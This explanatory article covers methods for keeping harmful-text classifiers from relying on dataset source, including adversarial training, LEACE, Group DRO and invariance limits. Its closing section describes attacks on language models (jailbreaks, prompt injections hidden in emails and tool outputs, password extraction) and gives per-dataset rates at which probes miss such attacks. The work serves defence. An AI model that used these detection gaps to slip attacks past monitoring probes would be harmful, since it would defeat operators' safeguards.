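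The difference arises because the adversary and the network are trained together. The network only has to produce activations that the current adversary can't use, so a new classifier trained from scratch can detect patterns that this adversary missed. Elazar and Goldberg found that some of the remaining information was in rare words used mostly by one group, possibly because the training data had too few examples for the network to adjust to them.

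They tried larger adversaries, higher values of λ, and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but the network could not learn its main task with ten adversaries or with λ set to 5.

Elazar and Goldberg then made sentiment correlate with dialect, which is closer to the situation of a developer whose harmful and benign texts come from different places. They tested on balanced tweets, so the new classifier could not score well by guessing the dialect from the sentiment. It identified the dialect 73.5% of the time without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Larger adversaries gave worse results, at 63.8% to 69.4%. The adversary removed much of the dialect information in both experiments, but its own accuracy was not a reliable measure of how much. To measure that, a developer has to train a fresh classifier to predict the source from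 the finished representation, which is the "Name That Dataset" test applied to activations.

### Erasing directions after training

Adversarial training requires control over how the network learns. Developers who build a probe on someone else's language model usually lack this control, but they can edit the activations before the probe receives them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection. Applied to two sources, it works as follows:

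1. Train a linear classifier to predict the source. It multiplies the activations x by a list of weights w and adds up the products, giving the score w·x.
2. Remove what the classifier uses by replacing every x with x − (w·x / w·w) w. The score w·x is now zero for every text.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited activations, and repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of the procedure to vectors of words with a strong male or female association. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 49.3%. But a neural network with one hidden layer still classified 85.0% of the words correctly, because the procedure removes only the information that a weighted sum can use.

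Each round also removes a direction that may carry other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one well-chosen projection, based on the average vector of each group, protects against linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds do and disturbs the relations between other words less. *LEACE* (2023) explains why averages are enough. A linear classifier only adds up weighted activations, so its average score for a source depends only on that source's average activations. If these averages are the same for all sources, no linear classifier can give one source a higher average score than another. The paper proves that no linear classifier can predict the source with a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if the averages are equal. This holds for every convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression.

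The method of the same name (short for least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − x̄)

Here x̄ is the average over all texts. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally and are uncorrelated, P keeps only the directions in which the sources' averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The result is the part of x that lets a linear classifier identify the source, and the formula subtracts it from x. With 17 datasets, this part spans at most 16 directions. In a test on BERT with 18 parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some part-of-speech information.

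According to *LEACE*, Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022, by proof and experiment, that nullspace projection causes needless damage to useful parts of a representation. This can happen when source and label are correlated. If most forum posts are abusive, a classifier trained to recognise the forum will give weight to signs of abuse, and the projection will then remove them along with the signs of the forum.

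LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and it is exact only for the texts used to calculate the averages. The first limit doesn't matter for Fomin's probe for malicious prompts, which is linear, but it does matter for a deep network that processes the edited activations. *Shielded Representations* (2023) describes a method that uses neural classifiers instead of linear ones to find what to remove. But *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

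### When erasing the source erases the label

"Domain-invariant" can mean that a representation has the same distribution in every source overall, or only within each class, so that harmful texts from one source look like harmful texts from another. Adversarial training and LEACE, in their standard forms, aim for overall invariance. This is the wrong target when sources contain different shares of harmful texts, even if the erasure is perfect.

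Making a representation's distribution identical across datasets forces classifiers to make errors when the datasets contain different shares of abusive posts. In Wiegand and colleagues' comparison, 14.1% of posts in the Founta data are abusive, as are 58.1% in the Kumar data. If a representation had exactly the same distribution in both, any classifier using only that representation would flag the same share of posts in both. Whatever that share is, the error rates on the two datasets must add up to at least 44 percentage points, the difference between 58.1 and 14.1, so the average error is at least 22%.

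He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a version of this for linear erasure. If label and source are correlated and the edited activations still carry linear information about the label, the source's averages can be equal overall or within each class, but not both. An example shows why. Suppose half the texts come from a forum and half from a news site, and 90% of the forum texts but only 10% of the news texts are harmful. A classifier that ignores the source gives harmful texts an average score of 1 and benign texts an average of 0. Forum texts then average 0.9 and news texts 0.1, simply because more of the forum texts are harmful. LEACE requires the two averages to be equal, so the forum's scores must fall by 0.8 relative to the news site's:

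| Text | Average score before erasure | Average score after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, forum | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Benign, forum | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Harmful, news | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Benign, news | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A harmful forum text now scores barely above a benign news text, and such pairs make up 81% of all pairs of one harmful and one benign text. He and colleagues give a formula for the drop in performance when scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in all four groups. If the two classes are three standard deviations apart, the AUC is 0.983 before erasure. If erasure only shifts the scores as in the table, the AUC falls to about 0.725, even though the original classifier used no shortcut. The shift may be less simple in practice because developers can retrain the classifier after erasure, but the proof applies to the retrained classifier too.

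In an experiment in *LEACE*, researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited representations. Men and women had the same average representation overall but not within each profession, and the retrained classifier could use the remaining differences.

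The alternative is to equalise the averages within each class. Ravfogel et al. had moved towards this by training each round's classifier on texts from one randomly chosen class. He et al. changed LEACE's formula to remove only the differences within classes. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the unwanted attribute was a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The new version recovered most of the accuracy that standard LEACE had cost a linear classifier, while the tube remained about as hard to detect within each class. They tested only images, so the size of the benefit for text is unknown.

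Within-class erasure also needs sources that contain both classes. If all the harmful texts come from one source and all the benign ones from another, each class has only one source, so there is no difference between sources to remove within it. Overall erasure would make the averages of harmful and benign texts equal, and a linear classifier could then no longer detect harm. This is the neural counterpart of a collection in which every LD score is zero. Most of the datasets in Fomin's benchmark contain only one class. A later section describes how these methods have since failed on malicious prompts.

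### Training for the worst source or for agreement

Other methods leave the source information in the representation and try to stop the classifier from relying on it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training texts, so a shortcut that works in most sources pays off even if it fails in one. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

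minimise max over g of L_g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. Developers define the groups in advance, for instance by source, or by source and label together.

In Hongmin Li's model of one true signal and one shortcut, Group DRO helps only if the shortcut is less accurate than the true signal in at least one training source. Suppose the true signal is right 77.5% of the time everywhere, as in Li's simulation, and there are two equally large training sources. If the shortcut is always right in the first source and right 75% of the time in the second, its average accuracy is 87.5%, so ordinary training relies on it. Group DRO optimizes for the worst source, so it relies on the true signal, which is more accurate than the shortcut in the second source. If the shortcut were right 80% of the time there, Group DRO would also rely on the shortcut.

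Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. The ideal is a representation for which one classifier is the best possible in all sources at once. A practical version multiplies the classifier's score s by a number w and checks whether any source would have a lower loss if w moved away from 1:

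minimise Σ [ L_e + λ (dL_e(w·s)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The sum covers all training sources e. In the example, a classifier that uses the shortcut should be certain in the first source, where the shortcut is always right, but only 75% or 80% confident in the second. No single scale suits both sources, so the penalty is positive. The true signal is right 77.5% of the time in each source, so one level of confidence suits both and the penalty can be zero. Invariant risk minimisation can therefore reject the shortcut that is right 80% of the time in the second source, which Group DRO would keep. It can't reject a shortcut that is equally reliable in all training sources.

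Neither method solves the problem of sources with only one class. A classifier can label every text from these sources correctly by recognising the source. Its loss is then close to zero in every source, and rescaling its outputs would not improve the loss in any of them. Group DRO also has a problem with large networks, which can fit almost every training text. Once the loss is near zero in every group, minimising the highest loss is almost the same as minimising the average.

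### Comparison with ordinary training

In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used several image benchmarks to compare ordinary training with methods designed to generalise to new domains. When carefully tuned, ordinary training matched the specialised methods, so a published gain over it may reflect a poorly tuned baseline. Li cites their study among several that found that methods designed for robustness or invariance can still learn shortcuts or fail when the groups change. The comparison covered only images, but the experiments on text gave similar results, with the adversary alone gaining 0.1 points in language identification and 0.2 on Amazon reviews.

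Choosing λ is difficult because the developer has no labelled texts from the new domain. Cross-validation on the training sources is a poor guide because it favours settings that leave the shortcut in place. Ganin and colleagues instead trained a classifier on labelled reviews from one category, used it to label reviews from the new one, trained a second classifier on those labels, and tested the second classifier on held-out reviews from the first category. A low error suggests that the labels transferred well in both directions. With several labelled sources, a developer can choose the settings that work best on a source left out of training, but must then keep another source aside for the final test.

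## Why behaviour is a harder target than language

Lui and Baldwin's method relies on the fact that a language uses the same common forms in every domain, such as "the" in English. But people harass, threaten and ask for dangerous help in different ways in different domains, and more often in some than in others. Whether a text counts as harmful can also depend on its context and on a disputed definition.

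These differences limit what a classifier can achieve if it has to ignore the source. Since 2019, researchers have proved several such limits while studying fairness between groups of people and the transfer of classifiers between domains. The proofs are general, so they apply to any two sources with different shares of harmful texts.

### What harmful texts share

Yoder and colleagues cite the legal theorist Alexander Brown, who argues that several attributes make an expression more or less likely to count as hate speech. They compare this to Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblances, in which members of a family can look alike without all sharing any one feature. If hate speech is like this, a classifier may not find a feature that recurs throughout it the way "the" recurs throughout English.

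In Yoder and colleagues' lists of typical words, "oven" and "gas" are among the top ten for hate against Jews, "bomb" for hate against Muslims and Arabs, and "bathroom" for hate against LGBTQ+ people. But "oven" isn't a sign of hate on a cooking site, so a method that keeps only the words that work in every domain would discard it and lose some of the evidence that a post is antisemitic. Language identification still works after such losses because many other sequences carry the same information.

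Identifying a language also depends less on context than identifying abuse does. "I know where you live" may be a threat from a stranger or a joke from a friend, but it is English either way. Annotators rarely dispute what counts as English, but the builders of abuse datasets define abuse in different ways. Yoder and colleagues caution that their results describe what annotators have identified as hate speech, not any true sense of the term.

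Behaviour may also be a harder target because its true signal is less reliable. In Li's model of one true signal and one shortcut, if the true signal always matches the label, training still gives the shortcut some weight, but less than the true signal. The classifier then makes no errors on any source, even one where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. The shortcut can outweigh the true signal only when the true signal is imperfect. A page of text contains so many clues to its language that the true signal is nearly perfect, while the wording of a single post is often weak evidence of harm. Real classifiers have far more features than Li's model, so this is only a partial explanation.

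### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 500 texts from a gaming forum and 500 from an encyclopedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Of these, 400 forum texts and 100 talk-page texts are harmful. The developer considers three features: the word "server", a phrase that threatens the reader, and a call to "raid" someone's stream, meaning to flood their live video broadcast with abuse.

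| Feature | Harmful forum texts (400) | Benign forum texts (100) | Harmful talk-page texts (100) | Benign talk-page texts (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Server" | 240 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat phrase | 160 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Call to raid | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The word "server" occurs in 60% of forum texts, whether or not they are harmful, so it indicates only the source. The threat phrase occurs in 40% of harmful texts in both sources. The call to raid occurs in 40% of harmful forum texts and nowhere else, because talk pages have no streams to raid.

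The developer now copies the LD score, with harm in place of language and source in place of domain:

score(t) = IG_harm(t) − IG_source(t)

The word "server" appears in 300 texts, 80% of which are harmful. Of the 700 texts without it, 37.1% are harmful. The entropies of the two groups are 0.722 and 0.952 bits, and their weighted average is 0.883, so the word's information gain about harm is 1 − 0.883 = 0.117 bits. The same calculation for the source gives 0.396 bits. Each figure in the table is rounded after the full calculation.

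| Feature | Gain about harm | Gain about source | Score | Gain about source within each class | Score with that gain subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Server" | 0.117 | 0.396 | −0.279 | 0.279 | −0.161 |
| Threat phrase | 0.236 | 0.069 | 0.168 | 0.000 | 0.236 |
| Call to raid | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.118 |

Selecting features by this score correctly removes "server" and keeps the threat phrase. But the call to raid scores zero, even though every text containing it is harmful. All 160 of those texts also come from the forum, and each class and each source has 500 texts, so the call is exactly as informative about the source as about harm.

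The last two columns show a possible fix. The developer calculates the information gain about the source separately for harmful and benign texts, then averages the two. The threat phrase's score is no longer reduced, because harmful texts from both sources contain the phrase equally often. The original method subtracted 0.069 bits only because the forum has more harmful texts. The call to raid now scores 0.118 and stays on the list.

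However, the repair depends on the harm rates. If the developer keeps only 100 texts of each class from each source, the call to raid scores −0.010 after the within-class subtraction. The developer could instead measure only the gain about harm among texts from the same source, averaged over both sources. With the original 1,000 texts, this gain is 0 for "server", 0.168 for the threat phrase and 0.064 for the call to raid. It never falls below zero, so it can't penalise the call for being peculiar to the forum.

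It also would not penalise "announcer", one of the football words that predicted sexism in the Waseem data. If "announcer" occurred in 160 harmful forum texts and nowhere else, it would have the same counts as the call to raid, and the same value for every score calculated from those counts. A developer could tell that the call to raid is harassment and that "announcer" is an accident of data collection only by knowing what the words mean or by collecting more texts. Lui and Baldwin did not have to make this distinction because they could safely discard both kinds of feature.

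### Flagging the same share everywhere

The LD score only selects features, and the classifier trained on them can still flag different shares of texts in different sources. Here, a rule that flags every text with the threat phrase would flag 32% of forum texts and 8% of talk-page texts. A good sign of harm should appear more often in sources that contain more harm.

Standard adversarial training is stricter, because it aims for overall invariance. If it succeeds completely, every classifier flags the same share q of texts in both sources, as in the comparison of the Founta and Kumar data. In the example, 80% of forum texts and 20% of talk-page texts are harmful, so

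error on forum + error on talk pages ≥ |0.8 − q| + |q − 0.2| ≥ 0.6

At q = 0.5, the classifier flags 250 texts in each source. It misses at least 150 of the 400 harmful forum texts and wrongly flags at least 150 talk-page texts. That is at least 300 errors in 1,000 texts, or 30%, and no other value of q gives a lower minimum. A program that ignores the content, flags every forum text and passes every talk-page text would be wrong on only 20%.

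Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general version for two groups of people, such as men and women. If a classifier gives both groups the positive label at the same rate, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference between their true rates. The same proof works for two sources of text. Each error moves the number of flagged texts away from the number of harmful ones by at most one, so the share flagged in a source can differ from the share that is harmful by no more than the error rate. If the flagged shares are equal, the two error rates must add up to at least the difference between the harmful shares.

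The result holds for every algorithm and any amount of training data. It also implies that at least one group has an error rate of half the gap (30% in the example) or more. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for classifiers built on fair representations.

The bound weights both groups equally, whatever their sizes, so the average error over all texts can be low even when the error on the smaller group is high. If the forum supplied 900 texts and the talk pages 100, with harm rates unchanged, a classifier could flag 80% of each, make no errors on the forum texts and be wrong on 60% of the talk-page texts. Its average error would be only 6%.

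Requiring only partial invariance lowers the minimum error in proportion. If the classifier may flag 20 percentage points more of the forum texts than of the talk-page texts, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.4. If it may flag 60 points more, the bound no longer rules out perfect accuracy.

### Limits on learned representations

A developer who trains against an adversary controls the representation directly and the flagging rates only indirectly. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound for this case:

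ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_rep)²

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates in the two domains, d_labels measures how much the class proportions differ between the domains, and d_rep measures how much the representation distributions differ. d_labels and d_rep are both Jensen–Shannon distances, which range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

The bound holds when there are two classes, the text determines its label within each domain, one classifier makes all the predictions from the representation alone, and the label distance is at least as large as the representation distance. It still applies if each domain uses its own network to produce the representation, as long as one classifier serves both.

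In the invented example, d_labels is 0.527. With perfect invariance, d_rep is 0 and the bound is ½ × 0.527² = 0.139, much weaker than Zhao and Gordon's 0.6. It is still useful because it also covers partly invariant representations, although it falls to 0.054 at d_rep = 0.2. The proof also implies that a classifier must make some errors if removing source information brings the two sources closer than 0.527 in the representation.

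Equal harm rates do not make invariance safe either. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which each text is a single number. In the training domain, the numbers run from −1 to 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. In the new domain, they run from 1 to 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. A classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 positive is correct in both domains.

Now suppose a network moves both domains onto the range from 0 to 1 by adding 1 to the numbers in the first and subtracting 1 from those in the second. The distributions match perfectly, but the network has matched positive examples from one domain with negative examples from the other, because the upper half of the range is positive in one domain and the lower half in the other. Any label a classifier gives to a number is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add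 up to 1. Half of each domain is positive, so the lower bound is zero and does not reveal this error.

They also trained networks against an adversary on images of digits from three datasets, in four combinations of training and test data. The datasets contain the ten digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the test dataset rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the training dataset kept rising. The decline fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in other ways (some contain handwriting and one contains photographs of house numbers), so the proportions may not be the only cause.

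Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, calculated how much information about the label can survive. They assume that the text determines both its label and its source. If a representation reveals nothing about the source, the most it can reveal about the label is

H(Y) − Δ × H(S)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the label, H(S) is the entropy of the source and Δ is the difference between the sources' harm rates. In the example this is 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 bits out of 1.

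A simple scheme reaches this limit. The representation marks 100 texts from each source as certainly harmful and another 100 from each as certainly benign. That leaves 300 forum texts, all harmful, and 300 talk-page texts, all benign. These 600 texts must all get the same mark, because any difference between their marks would reveal the source. A classifier can only guess on them and gets half wrong, which again makes 300 errors.

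Zhao, Dan and colleagues also considered the opposite case, a representation that predicts the label perfectly. The least source information it can contain is the information that the label itself carries about the source, which is 0.278 bits in the example. Someone who saw only a perfect detector's outputs, and guessed "forum" for every flagged text and "talk page" for every other text, would name the right source 80% of the time.

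When harm rates differ between sources, developers may be able to predict a text's source from a detector's outputs even if the detector uses no shortcut. The source-recognition test is therefore fairer when they run it separately on harmful texts and on benign texts.

### Invariance within each class

A classifier's decisions have within-class invariance if the share of harmful texts it flags is the same in every source, and so is the share of benign texts it flags. Fairness researchers call this equalized odds. A perfect classifier satisfies it because it flags every harmful text and no benign ones, whatever the source. In the example, such a classifier would flag 80% of forum texts and 20% of talk-page texts, which violates overall invariance.

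Enforcing within-class invariance can still make an imperfect classifier miss more harmful texts. Suppose no text contains both the threat phrase and the call to raid. A detector that flags either one catches 320 of the 400 harmful forum texts (80%) and 40 of the 100 harmful talk-page texts (40%), with no false alarms. To make the rates equal with these two features, the developer has to drop the call to raid. The detector then catches 40% in both sources. Its rate on the talk pages has not improved, and its total has fallen from 360 harmful texts to 200.

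A better remedy is to find more signs of harm on the talk pages. Perhaps harassers there follow a victim from article to article and undo each of the victim's edits. A detector that recognised this as reliably as it recognised calls to raid could catch equal shares of harm in both sources, even though its features would differ between them. So there is a case for requiring a detector's decisions, rather than each of its features, to be invariant across sources. But achieving this takes labelled examples of each source's own forms of harm, and the training data contains none from a new source.

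### How the labels arose

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, argue that the right kind of invariance depends on how the data came about. They start with a single text and a property Z that should not affect the classifier's output, such as formatting. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and nothing else had changed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

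f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. If Z is the presence of line breaks, for example, the classifier has to give a threat the same score with and without them.

Developers usually have only one version of each text, so they cannot check this directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out which patterns a counterfactually invariant classifier has to show in ordinary data:

| How the data arose | Distribution of scores that has to match across values of Z |
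|---|---|
| The label shapes the text | Within each class |
| The text determines the label, and an outside cause affects both the label and Z | Overall |
| The text determines the label, and the way people selected the data links the label to Z | Within each class, if the link is purely spurious |

A link between Z and the label is purely spurious if, once Z is known, the part of the text that Z does not affect contains all the text's information about the label.

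Collections of harmful text can fall into any of these rows. If a team sets out to write attacks, the label comes first and shapes the text, so within-class invariance is appropriate. If annotators label existing posts, the text determines the label, and the appropriate invariance depends on why harm is correlated with a forum's formatting. If the developers searched the forum for threats but sampled the talk pages at random, their selection created that correlation, and within-class invariance is again appropriate as long as the correlation is purely spurious.

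Overall invariance is appropriate if, for instance, the forum's annotators were stricter than the talk pages' annotators, because the source then affects both the formatting and the label. In the extreme case, both sources contain the same true share of harm, and the gap between 80% and 20% exists only in the labels. Many of the errors that overall invariance forces would then be disagreements with biased labels, not real mistakes. But many training sets combine attacks that a team wrote with posts that annotators labelled, so no single row describes them.

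To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty on differences in the distribution of scores, either overall or within each class. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in Amazon clothing reviews, for instance by changing "the" to "thexxxxx", and made the alterations correlate with the review's rating. The rating shapes the review, so the theory favours the within-class penalty. When they switched the alterations in the test reviews, the classifier trained with this penalty changed its prediction for 1.4% of the reviews. The lowest rate with the overall penalty was 2.8%, and a strong overall penalty also reduced accuracy.

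In another experiment, the classifier had to predict whether a product had the tag "Clothing", with positive or negative tone as the misleading clue. The overall penalty made the classifier more sensitive to changes of tone. When the task was to predict whether readers found a review helpful, the text determined the label and an outside cause linked the label to tone. In this case, the overall penalty worked best on data where that link was different, and a classifier trained without a penalty did worse than chance on one such test set. These results support the claim that the wrong kind of invariance can do harm, but the researchers controlled the strength of the misleading link, and the texts were product reviews.

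The theory also does not cover every use of the word "source". Veitch and colleagues warn against treating Z as a label for the domain. In their example of reviews from different websites, one would not expect a review's quality to stay the same if its author had written for another site. Likewise, it makes sense to ask how a classifier would score a call to raid without the forum's line breaks, but little sense to ask how it would score the same call written for a talk page, because the author would probably have attacked the victim in some other way.

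Counterfactual invariance can also discard useful evidence. Veitch and colleagues show that an invariant classifier ignores every part of the text that Z affects, even parts that help predict the label in every domain. They prove that the invariant classifier is the best choice for the worst case only under further conditions, including overlap, which requires every value of Z to occur with more than one label.

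### Sources with only one class

The overlap condition fails when a source contains only harmful or only benign texts, as most of the datasets in Fomin's benchmark do. Suppose all 500 forum texts in the example were harmful and all 500 talk-page texts were benign. "Server" still occurs in 60% of forum texts, and the threat phrase in 40% of harmful texts. The gain about harm is now 0.396 bits for "server" and 0.236 bits for the threat phrase, and each feature's gain about the source is identical.

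Subtracting the source gain therefore gives both features a score of zero, which discards the evidence (the threat phrase) along with the shortcut ("server"). The within-class version has nothing to subtract, so it keeps both features and ranks "server" above the threat phrase.

More sources help only a little. Consider two wholly harmful sources and two wholly benign ones, with 250 texts each. A word that occurs in every text of one harmful source and nowhere else gives 0.311 bits of information about harm and 0.811 about the source, so it scores −0.5. A word that occurs in every harmful text and no benign one gives 1 bit about each, so it scores zero. No feature can score above zero, because the source always determines the class. But an email greeting that occurs in every benign text and no harmful one also scores zero.

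The within-class comparison can now find a phrase that appears in only one of the two harmful sources. It still can't find a feature that both harmful sources share and both benign sources lack, such as the style of a language model that wrote all the attacks. The data contain no harmless texts in that style, so no calculation on them can show whether the style or the harm predicts the label. A few harmless texts from the same language model would help answer this more than thousands of additional attacks would.

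### Sources that define harm differently

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues also proved a version of Ben-David's upper bound in which a term for differences in labelling takes the place of β:

error on the new domain ≤ error on the training domain + divergence + disagreement

The disagreement is the average difference between the two domains' rules for labelling the same text, calculated on whichever domain makes it smaller. Unlike β, it does not depend on which classifiers the developer considers. Making the distributions identical can increase it, as in the example with numbers between 0 and 1.

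Suppose the forum's annotators label insults between friends harmless and the talk pages' annotators label them harmful. A classifier that gives these insults the same label in both sources will be wrong in one of them, while a classifier that uses the source could match both sets of labels.

Within-class invariance doesn't resolve the conflict. Friendly insults are labelled harmful in one source and benign in the other, so each class can match across sources only if the representation no longer shows whether a text contains one. That could also remove evidence of hostile insults. Veitch and colleagues' guarantees don't apply either, because they assume that the same process connects texts and labels in every domain.

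Mixing datasets in equal parts, as Yoder and colleagues did, stops any one definition from dominating, but the labels still conflict. To resolve the conflict, a developer has to relabel texts under one definition or decide that different rules should apply in different places. A platform may well want stricter rules on a page for children than in a forum for adults. In that case, the classifier's input should include where the text was posted.

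### When the source is legitimate evidence

If harm really is more common in one place, the source is evidence about a text in the same way as its words. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds of harm = odds of harm in the source × likelihood ratio of the content

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a text's content is among harmful texts as among benign ones. In the invented example, the odds that a text is harmful are 4 to 1 on the forum and 1 to 4 on the talk pages. A likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 12 to 1 on the forum, a probability of 92%, and to 3 to 4 on the talk pages, or 43%. If these odds were accurate, giving both texts the same probability would be a mistake.

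Harm rates in training data usually reflect how people collected the texts. If only 2% of posts on the real forum are harmful, a post with the same wording has about a 6% chance of being harmful, not 92%. A classifier that learned the training rate would flag many harmless posts.

The real rate of harmful texts in each source can also change, and the source can then become a worse guide than the content, as the shortcut did in Li's simulation. Guessing from the source alone is right for 80% of the training texts, but it would be right for only 60% if the share of harmful texts fell to 60% on the forum and rose to 40% on the talk pages.

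Overall accuracy also makes the source look more useful than it is. The program that flags every forum text correctly classifies 80% of the training texts, but it flags all 100 harmless forum texts and misses all 100 harmful talk-page texts. A detector's main job is often to compare texts from the same place, such as finding the worse of two forum posts, and the source doesn't help with that.

Finally, the operator has to know the true source. A platform knows which of its forums a post appeared in, and the author can't easily falsify that. A company that screens prompts to a language model often has only the text, and anyone can make an attack look like an email. In that case, wording that suggests a source is much weaker evidence than a reliable record of where the text came from.

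When the record is reliable, a developer can keep evidence from content separate from evidence about source. The content classifier trains on data in which every source has equal weight in both classes, so that "server" has zero information gain about harm. The operator then multiplies the classifier's odds by the measured odds of harm in the text's source, and updates the measured odds when they change. Equal weighting removes the conflict between overall and within-class invariance, because every source then has the same harm rate. It requires both classes in every source, and measuring the real rates requires labelling random samples. At a harm rate of 1%, a sample of 2,000 texts would contain about 20 harmful ones, enough for a rough estimate of the rate but far too few to train a classifier.

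## Malicious-prompt classifiers tested on unseen datasets, 2026

In theory, most methods of removing source information fail when each source contains only malicious or only benign texts, which is largely the case for public collections of malicious prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Fomin of the security company Zenity measured how much accuracy classifiers lose on datasets they were not trained on, and tried seven ways to reduce the loss.

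### The benchmark

Fomin's benchmark covers four kinds of attack. Harmful requests are direct requests for something a language model should refuse. Jailbreaks are prompts meant to get past the model's safety training, for instance through role-play. Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in text the model processes for someone else, such as an email or a software tool's output. Extraction attacks are attempts to obtain secret information, such as a password. About 47% of the benchmark's 105,000 texts are malicious.

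Some of the datasets are easy to recognise for reasons unrelated to the attack. Every text from Mosscap, a collection of password-extraction attempts, comes after the same system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model), which gives the password as "LIGHTHOUSE". InjecAgent's texts contain definitions of software tools. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) criticises several public collections, including the Deepset data in Fomin's benchmark, for repeating old attack templates and pairing them with very simple benign texts, such as short greetings. A filter that flags the word "ignore" can do well on such data.

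Unsurprisingly, then, a classifier could use Llama-3.1-8B's activations to identify the source dataset of 89.1% of the texts. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. The 96.6% reported earlier came from a recoded version of the activations, described below.

### Losses on unseen datasets

Fomin trained logistic-regression probes on four models. For every model, AUC was at least eight points lower under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing than under cross-validation.

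| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.910 under LODO, about the same as the one with 8 billion. A more flexible classifier, a small neural network trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, scored 0.841, seven points below the logistic regression.

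The results behind these averages differ widely between datasets. The next table shows the Llama-3.1-8B probe's accuracy on each dataset when that dataset was left out of training. For a wholly malicious dataset, accuracy is the share of attacks the probe flagged, and for a wholly benign one, it is the share of texts the probe did not flag.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Texts | Malicious | Accuracy |
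|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 520 | 100% | 90.8% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests, some with added context | 400 | 100% | 42.8% |
| Yanismiraoui | jailbreaks in several languages | 1,034 | 100% | 55.8% |
| InjecAgent | injections in tool outputs | 1,054 | 100% | 98.9% |
| LLMail | injections in emails | 9,998 | 100% | 71.4% |
| Mosscap | password extraction | 10,114 | 100% | 79.4% |
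| BIPIA | injections in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95.3% | 63.1% |
| WildJailbreak | jailbreaks | 2,210 | 90.5% | 78.6% |
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks and injections | 10,000 | 49.7% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks and role-play | 5,000 | 40.0% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | injections | 546 | 37.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | manipulation of context | 8,236 | 30.3% | 96.7% |
| Enron | emails | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% |
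| 10k Prompts | varied prompts | 9,924 | 0% | 92.4% |
| SoftAge | varied prompts | 1,001 | 0% | 95.1% |
| OpenOrca | instructions | 9,997 | 0% | 98.0% |
| Dolly | instructions | 10,000 | 0% | 99.6% |

Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy with and without training texts from the same dataset. Leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 25.4 points on Jayavibhav, 20.1 on Mosscap and only 1.2 on SafeGuard. The average loss was 14 points. Jayavibhav is half malicious and half benign, so accuracy can fall sharply on a dataset the probe wasn't trained on even when that dataset contains both classes. The overall gap is smaller than many of these losses, partly because the probe rarely flags texts from Dolly or OpenOrca, whether or not it was trained on them.

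A developer could not have predicted which datasets a probe would perform poorly on. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on which layer's activations it used. When Fomin took Llama-3.1-8B's activations four tokens later, among the markers that introduce the model's reply, the share of LLMail attacks caught fell from 71.4% to 29.1%, but the share for HarmBench requests rose from 42.8% to 65.0%.

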